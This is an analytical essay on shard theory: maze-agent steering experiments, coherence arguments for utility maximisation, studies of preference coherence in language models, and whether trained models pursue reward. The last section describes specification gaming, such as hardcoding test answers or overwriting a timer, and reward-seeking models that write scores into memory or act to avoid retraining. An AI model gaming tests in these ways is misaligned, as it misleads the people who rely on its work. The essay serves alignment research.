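The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is weak. That distance is strongly correlated with the number of steps to the cheese (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. Dropping straight-line distance from the regression lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 of the networks that Langosco's team had trained, including this one, with cheese regions from 3×3 to 15×15. In all 13, the agent was less likely to go for the cheese when either of the other two distances was greater. The same was true of straight-line distance to the cheese in nine networks, but it had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. Grietzer and Turner called their analysis extensive but non-rigorous, and had low confidence in this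 effect.

An earlier version of the regression, which included a fourth distance from the decision square to the corner, shows how easy it is to explain a result after the fact. The team expected the agent to go for the cheese less often when the corner was far away, because such situations are less like training. They found the opposite, and later treated that result as a statistical artefact. A reader of the March post thought the result was to be expected, because a distant corner takes more effort to reach.

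The link between the cheese and the corner is much stronger, and the simple discounting formula doesn't explain it, though a slightly richer utility function might. Grietzer and Turner describe an agent that gains more value on each turn the closer it is to the corner, gains a fixed amount for standing on the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubted that this model would match the data in detail, but they hadn't checked and thought it deserved a fair chance. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so the test is whether a simple one predicts the agent's choices as well as a shard model does. Grietzer and Turner also suspected that the agent's priorities change as it moves through the maze. Choices at the decision square can't show whether this happens, so researchers need to compare the agent's choices from many places in the same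 maze.

### Eleven channels and one number

Roger had doubted that a network contains separable pieces at all. Behaviour alone can't settle that, so the team looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the image and choosing a step. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 in total. Each grid, called a channel, is roughly a coarse map of the maze. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was, and the team eventually found 11 channels that tracked the cheese this way.

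To test whether the network used the 11 channels, Mini and colleagues copied their activations from a run on a second maze and pasted them in while the network processed the first. If these channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Over 200 mazes, pasting from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

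A second measurement was less clear. The team averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the first group carried only the cheese's location, the figure of 0.88% should be close to zero, but it is larger than either figure for the other channels. Turner found this result weaker than he would have expected if the team's hypothesis were right. The team suspected that it had picked channels with large effects on behaviour generally, and noted that an average over all squares can hide a big change at a few important ones. The channels evidently track the cheese, but they probably also carry other information.

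In one experiment, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen spot in the maze, and the agent often walked to that spot and ignored the real cheese. Readers had given probabilities of between 1% and 40% that editing at most 0.01% of the activations would send the agent to a range of destinations in at least three-quarters of mazes. This edit changed one of 32,768 activations, about 0.003%, which is within that limit. It gave only partial control, as places far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. In reply to a reader, Turner estimated, without calculating it, that in the largest mazes an edit to about 11 activations would draw the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

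Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. On 13×13 mazes, the geometric mean probability of a correct step along the path to the target rose from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

### Motivation or belief?

One reader of the March post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. If so, editing the channel is like moving the cheese, and an agent with a single fixed goal would also head for the new location.

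Turner replied that any motivation must ultimately be made of parts that look unmotivated on their own, and that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing what it pursues. Grietzer answered that the channels seem to encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions, so they aren't interchangeable copies of one belief. Channel 42, for instance, steered the agent only in certain parts of the maze. The reader accepted that edits to beliefs can redirect behaviour, but didn't expect them to give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans.

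The objection greatly limits what the channel experiments show about bidding. An agent that pursued only cheese would also need to represent the cheese's location, and might well store it in several places. Grietzer's point about channel 42 is the one part of the evidence that a single belief wouldn't explain, but the team hadn't worked out how the later layers use any of these channels. Reader D had anticipated the problem, and gave only about a 12% chance that the team could change what the agent pursued, and not just where it perceives the cheese, without harming its general ability to solve mazes.

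Another set of experiments comes closer to changing one influence without changing another. The researchers recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every step made the agent mostly ignore the cheese and head for the corner. They built a similar vector from mazes with and without a path to the extreme top-right, and adding it drew the agent more strongly towards the corner. When they made both changes at once in one example, both effects appeared. This is good evidence that the two influences are at least partly separable, which Roger doubted.

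A simple sum of bids doesn't easily explain the effects of the cheese and corner vectors. If subtracting the cheese vector turned down a cheese shard, adding it should turn the shard up, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting the corner vector had no effect either. Grietzer's explanation for the cheese result was that the vector affects perception. On this account, subtracting it hides the cheese at one location, whereas adding it gives no new information to a network that already detects the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze worked in others only if their cheese was within about two squares of the same position, which supports this explanation. For the corner vector, the team guessed that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, but that doesn't explain why subtracting the vector didn't lower that priority.

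### What the result says about selection for reward

Turner also concluded that the result refutes the most confident versions of the idea that reinforcement learning selects whichever goals earn the most reward. In these mazes, going to the corner region did not earn the full reward, because the cheese could be on any open square within it. A process that selected strictly for reward-maximising goals should therefore have produced an agent that always went for the cheese.

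One reader doubted that anybody held such a view, since it would also predict networks that simply memorise their training data. The argument is also weak because an agent that heads for the corner until it is near the cheese, and then for the cheese, earns full reward in training. Selection for reward is compatible with that combination, even though neither influence would earn full reward alone. The experiment does count against the assumption that training for reward must leave an agent with one goal that would itself have maximised reward.

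### Would a stronger agent just find the cheese?

A commenter on the April post argued that the network was too weak to tell us much about smarter agents. The commenter thought a larger network might learn an explicit method for finding paths, and expected "the agent looks for cheese" to become a simpler and more accurate description as performance improved, at or even below human-level ability.

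Turner didn't think the network was weak. It found the cheese almost every time in training, and Langosco's team had taught the task to a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Mini had trained new networks of the same design and found similar behaviour. Turner thought this architecture made explicit search very awkward to learn, and that an agent could in any case choose actions for their consequences without having the same objective in every situation.

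The commenter then proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes and measuring how often it found the cheese in new ones. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning method that trains a world model alongside a network that chooses actions and another that evaluates them. The original agent had found the cheese 69% of the time in the team's first count. The commenter offered even odds that DreamerV3 would exceed 90%, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%. Turner said that more than 90% would be somewhat surprising and more than 99% very surprising. The exchange ended without an experiment.

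Both expected DreamerV3 to learn the task faster, but they disagreed mainly about how it would generalise. Turner also thought the outcome would matter little for language models, which in 2023 were improving mainly through more data and parameters rather than more sophisticated reinforcement learning. Developers have since greatly increased the reinforcement learning they do on language models, so that argument is now weaker.

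Another commenter blamed the simplicity of the task more than the size of the network. The first commenter suggested that scattering the cheese over 25 fixed squares throughout the maze during training would produce an agent that only sought cheese. Turner agreed that this might bring the agent closer to that, but pointed out that even the agent trained with a 15×15 cheese region sometimes went to the top-right corner. Langosco's CoinRun experiments, which varied the coin's position, suggest that the first commenter was at least partly right, but they don't favour either theory, because shard theorists would predict the same result.

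### Later work on goals inside agents

More recent studies have found goals and plans inside other kinds of agent, mostly without testing how goals compete. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations, to recognise the routes the agent would walk and push boxes along. They then added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations. In levels where the agent would normally take a short route, this steered it onto a long one. The changes to its walking route worked at every layer they tried. They used vectors from untrained probes as a control.

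This experiment answers part of the objection about channel 55, because the researchers changed the agent's plan and not just where it located an object. It supports the idea that an agent trained only by reward can contain a planner. But the agent was still trying to solve the puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show whether several influences had competed to determine the plan.

For language models, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a more careful version of the swapping test. The researchers decoded maps and planned routes from a model navigating grids, then copied activations between versions of a grid with either the agent or the goal moved. They used only pairs of grids that had different best moves and in which the model had chosen a best move both times. A changed move after the swap therefore couldn't simply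 reflect bad play, which is harder to rule out in the maze experiments. The decoded plans were rough, and even after the model had reasoned about the task, the decoder got the route length exactly right only 19% of the time, though it was usually off by only one step.

The nearest thing to an experiment on choosing between goals is *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers placed several possible tasks in a scene and replaced the instruction with meaningless filler. Editing one layer was enough to make four different models carry out a chosen task again. The researchers computed the edit from runs in the same scene with the real instruction, so it restored a goal the model could already pursue. They didn't test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

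That missing test is the most important one for the bidding account. Researchers could use one set of mazes to estimate how strongly the cheese and the corner each attract the agent in different contexts, and to settle on one rule for combining the two. They could then predict the agent's choices in new mazes, including its choices when they turn one influence down. The results would support bidding if the rule predicted these choices better than a single utility function with the same number of adjustable parameters. If the utility function did equally well, or every new kind of maze required a new rule, the case for bidding would be weaker. If DreamerV3, trained with the cheese in the same small region, went to the cheese more than 99% of the time wherever the cheese was placed, the competition between cheese and corner would look like a weakness of one kind of network and not a general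 result of training by reward.

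## Whether the influences merge into one stable goal

The maze agent could not notice that it treated cheese differently in different mazes, or decide to stop. A more capable agent might do both. Many people who expect advanced systems to become utility maximisers accept that training may first produce separate influences. They argue that conflicts between these influences put an agent at a disadvantage, and that more training or reflection will remove the conflicts until one goal remains.

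### What a utility maximiser would not do

On AXRP, Pope explained that people hide Oreos from themselves because their values depend on context. Suppose that eating the packet scores +1 on a biscuit shard and −1 on a fitness shard. While a person plans their week, the biscuit shard has a weight of 1 and the fitness shard a weight of 5, so eating scores 1 − 5 = −4. When the packet is in view, the biscuit shard's weight rises to 10, so eating scores 10 − 5 = +5. If the person can predict this while planning, it makes sense to hide the packet, as long as the effort of hiding it scores above −4.

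An agent that gave fixed weights to biscuits and fitness would have no such reason to hide the packet, because seeing it would not change what the agent did. The agent might still hide the packet if it found cravings unpleasant, but then its utility function would also need a term for cravings.

If we can keep adding terms, a utility function can fit anything. For any agent, we can define

U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one the agent would take, and 0 otherwise

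and the agent will maximise this function whatever it does. Pope's example is a brick, which maximises its compliance with the laws of physics. He also points out that researchers can rewrite a neural network as an optimiser with an "energy function", whose minimum is always the output the network would have given. For a network f, the simplest such function is E(x, y) = (y − f(x))², which is smallest when y = f(x). The rewritten network really does optimise something, but the function tells us no more about what it wants than its weights did.

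Saying that an agent maximises utility is therefore informative only if the utility function is simple or depends only on outcomes. A function of outcomes could depend on how many biscuits the person eats and how fit they are, but not on whether the packet was in view when they chose.

An agent with contextual influences can still be a utility maximiser. One critic of shard theory pointed out that influences that act at different times can add up to coherent behaviour. One of them might even be a habit of checking plans for waste. We therefore need to know whether anything pushes the influences towards coherence, and how far.

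### The argument for merging

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent whose preferences change with context will sometimes pay to undo what it paid for earlier.
2. It thereby loses things that its own influences favour.
3. Training will remove such conflicts, or the agent will remove them once it can reflect.
4. An agent with no such conflicts left maximises a single utility function.

Suppose an agent in a bakery pays a trader $1 to swap its gym pass for a box of doughnuts. Later, in front of a mirror, it pays $1 to swap them back. It has the pass again but $2 less, and after 50 rounds it has lost $100. Philosophers call this a money pump. If we measure utility in dollars, the first trade requires U(doughnuts) − U(pass) > 1 and the second requires U(pass) − U(doughnuts) > 1. Adding the two gives 0 > 2, so no single utility function over these outcomes can explain both trades.

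Whether this is a mistake depends on how we describe the outcomes. Someone who pays to swap sunglasses for an umbrella when it rains, and pays to swap back when the sun comes out, isn't being exploited, because they wanted to stay dry and then to see properly, and they got both. The agent with the gym pass loses only if it gets nothing from holding the doughnuts in between.

The second premise is easier to see without a trader. Turner once described an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, but whose thoughts of dogs distract it from its work, so that it ends up with less of both. Suppose such an agent regularly faces these two choices:

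| Situation | Nearby option | Distant option |
|---|---|---|
| A dog is nearby | 1 hour with a dog | 3 diamonds |
| A diamond is nearby | 1 diamond | 3 hours with dogs |

Suppose an agent has one shard that values time with dogs and another that values diamonds. It chooses first between an hour with a nearby dog and three distant diamonds, then between one nearby diamond and three hours with a distant dog. If it always takes the nearby option, it gets one hour and one diamond. If it takes the distant option both times, it gets three of each. An agent that valued an hour with a dog and a diamond equally in every context would choose the distant options. Both shards would therefore gain from a fixed exchange rate, which is the main reason to expect them to adopt one.

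### Would training remove the conflicts?

In their central essay, Pope and Turner expect training to remove some conflicts between influences. A baby who kept turning back and forth between juice and a friendly adult would reach neither, so reinforcement should favour plans that settle on one of them.

This works best when the whole conflict falls within one episode, because REINFORCE credits an action only with reward from the same episode. If an agent swaps the pass and swaps it back in a single episode, and money counts towards its reward, training will make the round trip less likely. If the swaps happen in separate episodes, and a different rater approves of each, training will strengthen both. Most of a chatbot's conversations are separate episodes, so a model can urge caution to one user and boldness to another in similar circumstances without any reward depending on the combination.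 Training should therefore make an agent coherent within a task well before it makes it coherent across tasks. The pressure towards coherence will grow as developers train agents on longer tasks, because more conflicts will fall within a single episode.

### Bargaining, power and reflection

An agent that can reflect might remove the remaining conflicts itself. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) describes a hypothetical case. Engineers pretrain a robot, teach it to imitate people, and then reward it for approaching diamonds. It acquires shards for diamonds, power, reward and games, and a weak one for human approval. Sometimes it goes to look at a nearby diamond and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it collected the 100 first and looked afterwards, each of its diamond subshards would do at least as well. The robot therefore modifies itself to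 choose more consistently. Turner calls this a "values handshake", and in the story it leaves the robot with one utility function that is active in every situation.

Turner made up the story's details and doesn't predict that events will go this way. In a note added in December 2022, he wrote that the story isn't about building a diamond maximiser. He thought getting an agent to settle on maximising one familiar quantity would be "extremely hard and anti-natural". The merged function in the story has terms for several things, although diamonds dominate.

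Wei Dai asked whether agents made of shards would eventually become expected utility maximisers. Turner thought many kinds would, but considered this a fairly mild claim. In his view, the agent adopts a utility function to guide its decisions, and would reject any function it could foresee leading to results that conflict with its shards. Dai replied that the shards might not be capable enough to choose well, and that competition might force an agent to become more of an optimiser before it was ready. Both problems affect which utility function the agent adopts more than whether it adopts one.

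The bargaining account has a gap that neither of them discussed. Turner's handshake includes only the shards that are active at the time, and a shard is usually inactive. When the person with the Oreos plans the week, the biscuit shard has little influence on the plan, and when it later becomes active, it need not act in line with an agreement it wasn't part of. The agreement will hold only if the agent can change its own weights or control its surroundings, as the person does by hiding the packet. Controlling the surroundings can make behaviour look coherent even though the shards remain separate.

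Chan's fifth thesis describes a more one-sided process, in which strategic shards gain control over the rest. A shard for health might steer a person away from the sweet shop, so that the shard for sweets never becomes active and training never strengthens it. Chan models this by having each shard determine the agent's action with a probability given by a softmax over the shards' strengths. If two shards both have strength 0, each determines the action half the time. If reinforcement raises the strategic shard's strength to 3, the other shard determines the action only 5% of the time, and at a strength of 5, less than 1%.

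This model gives each shard the same strength in every context, but a shard is by definition stronger in some contexts than in others. Under the REINFORCE rule, the weights attached to a cue change only when the cue is present. Avoiding the sweet shop therefore stops the shop's influence from growing, but also keeps penalties from weakening it. The influence could return at full strength the next time the person walks in. Chan suggests that regularisation, which in some forms shrinks unused weights, would speed up its decline. Without regularisation, an agent could behave for years as if it had one goal and still keep the old influences.

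Reflection might do more than training to combine these influences. One essay that builds on shard theory points out that people can change their behaviour quickly. Someone who has given to local charities since childhood may stop after reading a utilitarian argument, although any utilitarian shard must be far too new to outweigh the old one. The essay proposes that people have a planner that tries to satisfy the weighted preferences of all their shards, and that it has to compile those shards into something it can plan with. There is often more than one way to do this. A person who panics on seeing a spider could treat the panic as a value ("I dislike spiders") or as an unwanted reflex to overcome. The essay also allows that the planner is sometimes overruled or switched off.

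Nate Soares raised a related objection to Turner's diamond story. People may strongly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but the enjoyment won't necessarily survive reflection just because it is stronger. If reflection does produce a single utility function, we may not be able to predict which one from the strengths of the original shards.

### Do coherence theorems require a utility function?

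Many arguments that advanced AI will maximise utility rely on so-called coherence theorems. These supposedly prove that an agent either maximises expected utility or follows a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems usually cited and found that none of them proves this.

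The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences over lotteries (options with uncertain outcomes). It proves that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
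- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative is the same.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture.

The theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents without such preferences can be led into dominated strategies, but Thornley argues that these arguments fail for completeness.

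Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. Now suppose they can either take the original egg or move on to a second choice, between the album and the egg minus a dollar. They might move on, since they don't prefer the egg to the album, and then take the egg minus a dollar, since they don't prefer the album to that either. They would end up with something worse than the egg they turned down.

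Agents with incomplete preferences can avoid losing money this way if they never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness. It also never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. An agent that follows the rule still has no utility function.

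This greatly weakens the fourth premise of the argument for merging. The agent with the gym pass has a different problem from the person with the egg, because it has a definite preference in each context. But it could also stop its losses without deciding what a box of doughnuts is worth in gym passes. It could swap only if both shards approve, and otherwise keep what it has. Its preferences would then be incomplete, and no trader could make money from them.

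John Wentworth, who works on mathematical theories of agency, had defended a similar picture in 2019. He argued that a committee whose members can each veto a trade need not maximise any utility function, and that nobody could exploit it. Soares persuaded him that he was wrong, and he explains why in *Why Not Subagents?*, using two people who must share a pizza:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
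|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone offers John and David random replacements for their shared pizza, and either of them can refuse. John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract under which John sometimes allows the first trade and David sometimes allows the second. If the contract makes each trade 10 percentage points more likely, the chance of ending with anchovy stays the same. On average, John loses 0.1 from the first trade and gains 0.2 from the second, while David gains 0.2 from the first and loses 0.1 from the second, so each is 0.1 better off.

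Wentworth claims that a group will keep finding such contracts until its preferences match those of a single utility maximiser. The pizza example shows that an agent nobody can exploit may still miss gains, which Thornley's rule doesn't prevent. But *Why Not Subagents?* lists several weaknesses in the general argument. The members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, they must agree about which offers are likely, and bargaining could break down. Shards may also differ from John and David, who each have a utility for every pizza and are both present when they sign. A shard that is closer to a reflex has no preferences over most outcomes and can't evaluate a contract.

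Coherence arguments may still describe a pressure, even if no theorem guarantees where it leads. Grace (2021) takes this position in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. The dogs and diamonds example supports a modest version of her claim. An agent gains by removing large and frequent conflicts, but the gain shrinks as the remaining conflicts become smaller and rarer, and at some point removing them may no longer be worth the effort.

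### The cost of a complete merger

Pope's main objection to merging concerns that effort. For its shards to strike every beneficial bargain, an agent would have to give each one a fixed weight that reflected all the contexts it might face, such as its average activation:

Wᵢ = Σ P(c) × aᵢ(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of context c, aᵢ(c) is how active shard i would be in it, and the sum runs over all contexts. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a context, there are more than a billion possible contexts, and with 60 features there are more than a billion billion. An agent that predicted its future contexts wrongly would also get the weights wrong.

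This rules out an exact merger, but an agent could estimate the average from a sample. If activations range from 0 to 1, a random sample of 10,000 contexts will usually put the average within about 0.01 of its true value. In Turner's diamond story, the agent has a reason to learn how it would react in each context. An agent that eats pretzels whenever it sees them will predict its own day badly unless it knows this about itself. However, a context that comes up once in a million probably won't be in the sample, and Turner also told Dai that an agent needs coherence most in the situations it expects to meet. We should therefore expect an agent that has partly merged its values to be consistent in familiar situations and to keep its old, conflicting influences in rare ones.

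Pope also thinks a merged function would be extremely complicated. People's values don't combine into a wish for as much money as possible, since nobody wants to turn the whole planet into money. This argument is persuasive and fits Turner's story, in which the bargain preserves something for each shard that takes part. It is less persuasive if a few strategic shards take over, because they could discard the others and leave a much simpler function.

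### Would a system with one aim be useful?

Pope predicted that a system with the same aim in every context would be useless, and gave the example of the model that steered every conversation to a wedding party. Filan objected that doing this also takes flexibility, since getting to a wedding from tax law is a different problem from getting there from football. Pope answered that the model wasn't flexible enough, since it sometimes dropped the conversation and started a new document.

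That answer shows only that this model pursued its aim badly. The aim was also poor, because the trainers had pushed the model too hard towards a crude measure of positive sentiment. A system that always tried to do what its user would want after careful thought would have the same aim everywhere and be very useful. It would write code for one user and comfort another, and both actions would serve that aim. Pope's forecast is therefore plausible for aims with a fixed subject, such as weddings or diamonds, but much less so for abstract ones. Usefulness also has more effect on which systems developers release than on which systems training can produce.

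### Ngo's complaint

The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that shard theorists neglect the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards. He thought they were so keen to reject the utility maximiser that they had mostly restated the common assumption that networks are sets of heuristics. He wanted an account of the whole range from heuristic to agent, in which small pieces combine into larger ones that pursue goals more and more deliberately. For example, a person's concern for the people around them can develop into a commitment to utilitarianism.

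Another critic said that the theory does not explain how rules such as "if a diamond is near, approach it" develop into shards that negotiate like rational agents. In this critic's view, the old puzzle of how a collection of heuristics becomes an agent remains, but now applies to the shards within the learner.

Turner replied to Ngo that he wasn't ignoring the question and had once written about it in some detail. He had also discussed a less closely related matter, how shards might converge on a utility function, in the diamond story and in his exchange with Dai. He admitted to the other critic that there was a substantial gap, and said he had been working on pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan reflectively. He also told Ngo that he had got stuck and burned out before getting beyond introductory material. He had also come to think that further theory was less important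 than checking whether real systems develop several contextual shards at all, which led to the maze experiments.

The argument that shards will merge into one stable goal depends on shards being able to foresee, compare and enforce agreements. Nobody has explained how reinforced habits acquire these abilities, but the lack of an explanation doesn't show that shards will stay too simple to merge.

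### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and made each model pick one by answering "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers for each pair into a probability that the model preferred one state to the other.

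Next, they fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. When such a formula predicts choices well, a single utility scale is enough to summarise them.

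Larger models gave more decisive answers, and utilities described their preferences better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random preferences would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

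This is good evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary, but it hardly distinguishes a utility maximiser from a collection of shards. In a fixed context, each shard's activation is a fixed number, so the weighted sum of their bids is itself a utility function. An agent made of shards could therefore have no cycles as long as the context stayed the same. The outcomes in the study varied widely, and thinking about parrots might activate different shards from thinking about property law, so the low rate of cycles does show some consistency across topics. But the models were always answering the same kind of abstract question, and an agent made of shards could answer consistently in that setting while choosing differently in others.

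Averaging a model's answers across both orders of the options also hides some of the effect of context. If a model always chose whichever option came first, each option would average 50%, and the model would appear indifferent. Averaging is a reasonable way to remove the effect of order, but the resulting coherence is a property of the averaged answers. A forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap unless researchers test whether slightly improving one option makes the model prefer it.

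Coherent answers to paired choices also do not show that a model acts on one goal. A model trained on enough human writing could rank outcomes by how good most people think they are, without ever using that ranking when it fixes a bug or books a flight. Answers can also depend on the form of the question, as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, where people priced one bet higher but chose the other. Researchers could run a similar test on language models by having them choose between outcomes and separately decide how much of a limited budget to spend on each. If the same utilities predicted both, that would be much stronger evidence for a single utility function.

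### Do they make more coherent mistakes?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence through mistakes. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas one that pursues no particular goal should go wrong in different ways. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. One measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model errs the same way every time, to 1, when all the error comes from variance.

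The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so to control for difficulty, the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

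On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose as the models got larger, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that greater scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

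Incoherence can rise when a model improves. If a model passes a programming test with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. A model that passes half the time scores 0.5 and is less consistent than one that always fails, which scores 0, but it is clearly better. A rise in incoherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean a loss of purpose, though this doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts, where accuracy was similar.

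These results count against the idea that current models' mistakes come mainly from one wrong goal, but they don't support shard theory either. Shard theory predicts systematic differences between contexts, while this experiment measures variation among attempts at the same task. An agent that reliably took doughnuts in bakeries and gym passes in front of mirrors would have an incoherence of 0. A shard theorist could reply that a model's own thoughts are part of its context, so a chance remark early in its reasoning may activate different influences later. But ordinary noise would have much the same effect. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 63% of attempts will go wrong within 100 steps.

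The two studies are compatible, though they seem to point in opposite directions. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues measured how widely longer attempts scatter around their average. A model can have a stable average and still vary a great deal, as the people in Fleeson's study of introversion did. Both studies used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

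A better test would vary the context and keep the outcomes fixed. Researchers could give an agent real control over a budget of time or money, and measure how much it uses to protect a user's privacy or finish a task sooner while it repairs software, plans a trip and advises someone in distress. They could then show the agent where its exchange rates differ between contexts and what it loses as a result, and let it revise them. If more capable agents settled on one rate and kept to it in unfamiliar situations, this would support merging. If a function with only a few terms then also predicted their choices everywhere, this would contradict shard theory's prediction. If the rates still differed, or the agents avoided losses only by refusing to reverse earlier trades, the influences would have become better organised without merging into one goal.

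## Whether trained models come to pursue reward itself

If a model's influences did merge into one goal, reward would be an obvious candidate because it is the one thing all training tasks have in common. For this reason, Chan expects broad training to select for systems that pursue reward. Turner predicted the opposite in 2022, writing that deep reinforcement learning agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". A 2023 note limits the scope of his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

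The words "intrinsically" and "primarily" both narrow the claim. A student who wants good marks only to get into medical school doesn't value marks intrinsically, and the prediction allows for models that value reward in the same way. It also allows for models that care about reward a little, and Turner expected intelligent agents to do so, as many people seem to. He guessed that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Evidence that a model sometimes cares about reward therefore doesn't refute his prediction.

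### Reward optimisation, reward-seeking and specification gaming

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and receives a reward if the function passes some tests.

A model asked to write a sorting function could game the specification by writing code that recognises the lists in the tests and returns the expected answers. The function would pass without sorting anything. The model may do this without pursuing reward, perhaps because it has picked up a habit of getting round difficult tests.

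A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about the grader. If it thinks the grader likes short code, it writes short code, even if the user asked for something longer and easier to read. It might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want to give its developers no reason to retrain it. It can also behave well, as long as it thinks good behaviour earns the reward.

A reward optimiser that had to choose between the reward and a working function would choose the reward. If it could write a high score directly into the computer's memory, it would do that and leave the lists unsorted.

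In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" for both specification gaming and reward optimisation. Turner blames this usage for the common belief that models which cheat on tests have proved him wrong. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* adds that the phrase sometimes means that training rewarded something the developers didn't want, such as flattery, and sometimes that a model cheats on a task described in its prompt. For instance, a model told that its haiku will be scored on syllables and nature words can write "Tree tree tree tree tree". It may do so even if no flawed reward taught it to cheat, because training on documents about cheating can also teach it to cheat.

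Some cases are hard to classify as either reward tampering or specification gaming. One reader of Turner's follow-up essay described a model that was asked to speed up a computation and overwrote the timer so that it read zero. The reader thought this looked like reward tampering. Another replied that a timer, like a camera, is only an input to the reward function, so fooling it is still specification gaming.

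A model's stated reasons don't establish whether it pursues reward itself, either. Turner lists four things a model might mean when it writes that it should do something to get higher reward. It could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking it for its own sake. Only the last would count against the 2022 prediction.

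### Why Turner revised his argument

According to the 2022 argument, reward could become an agent's main goal only if thoughts about reward guided its decisions early, before other motivations took hold. Turner thought this was unlikely, and gave the example of an agent that puts trash away in a room with blue walls. Nobody worries that it will start to think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, do it" and end up caring about blue walls. At the time, he thought reward was no more likely than the colour of the walls to enter the agent's thinking.

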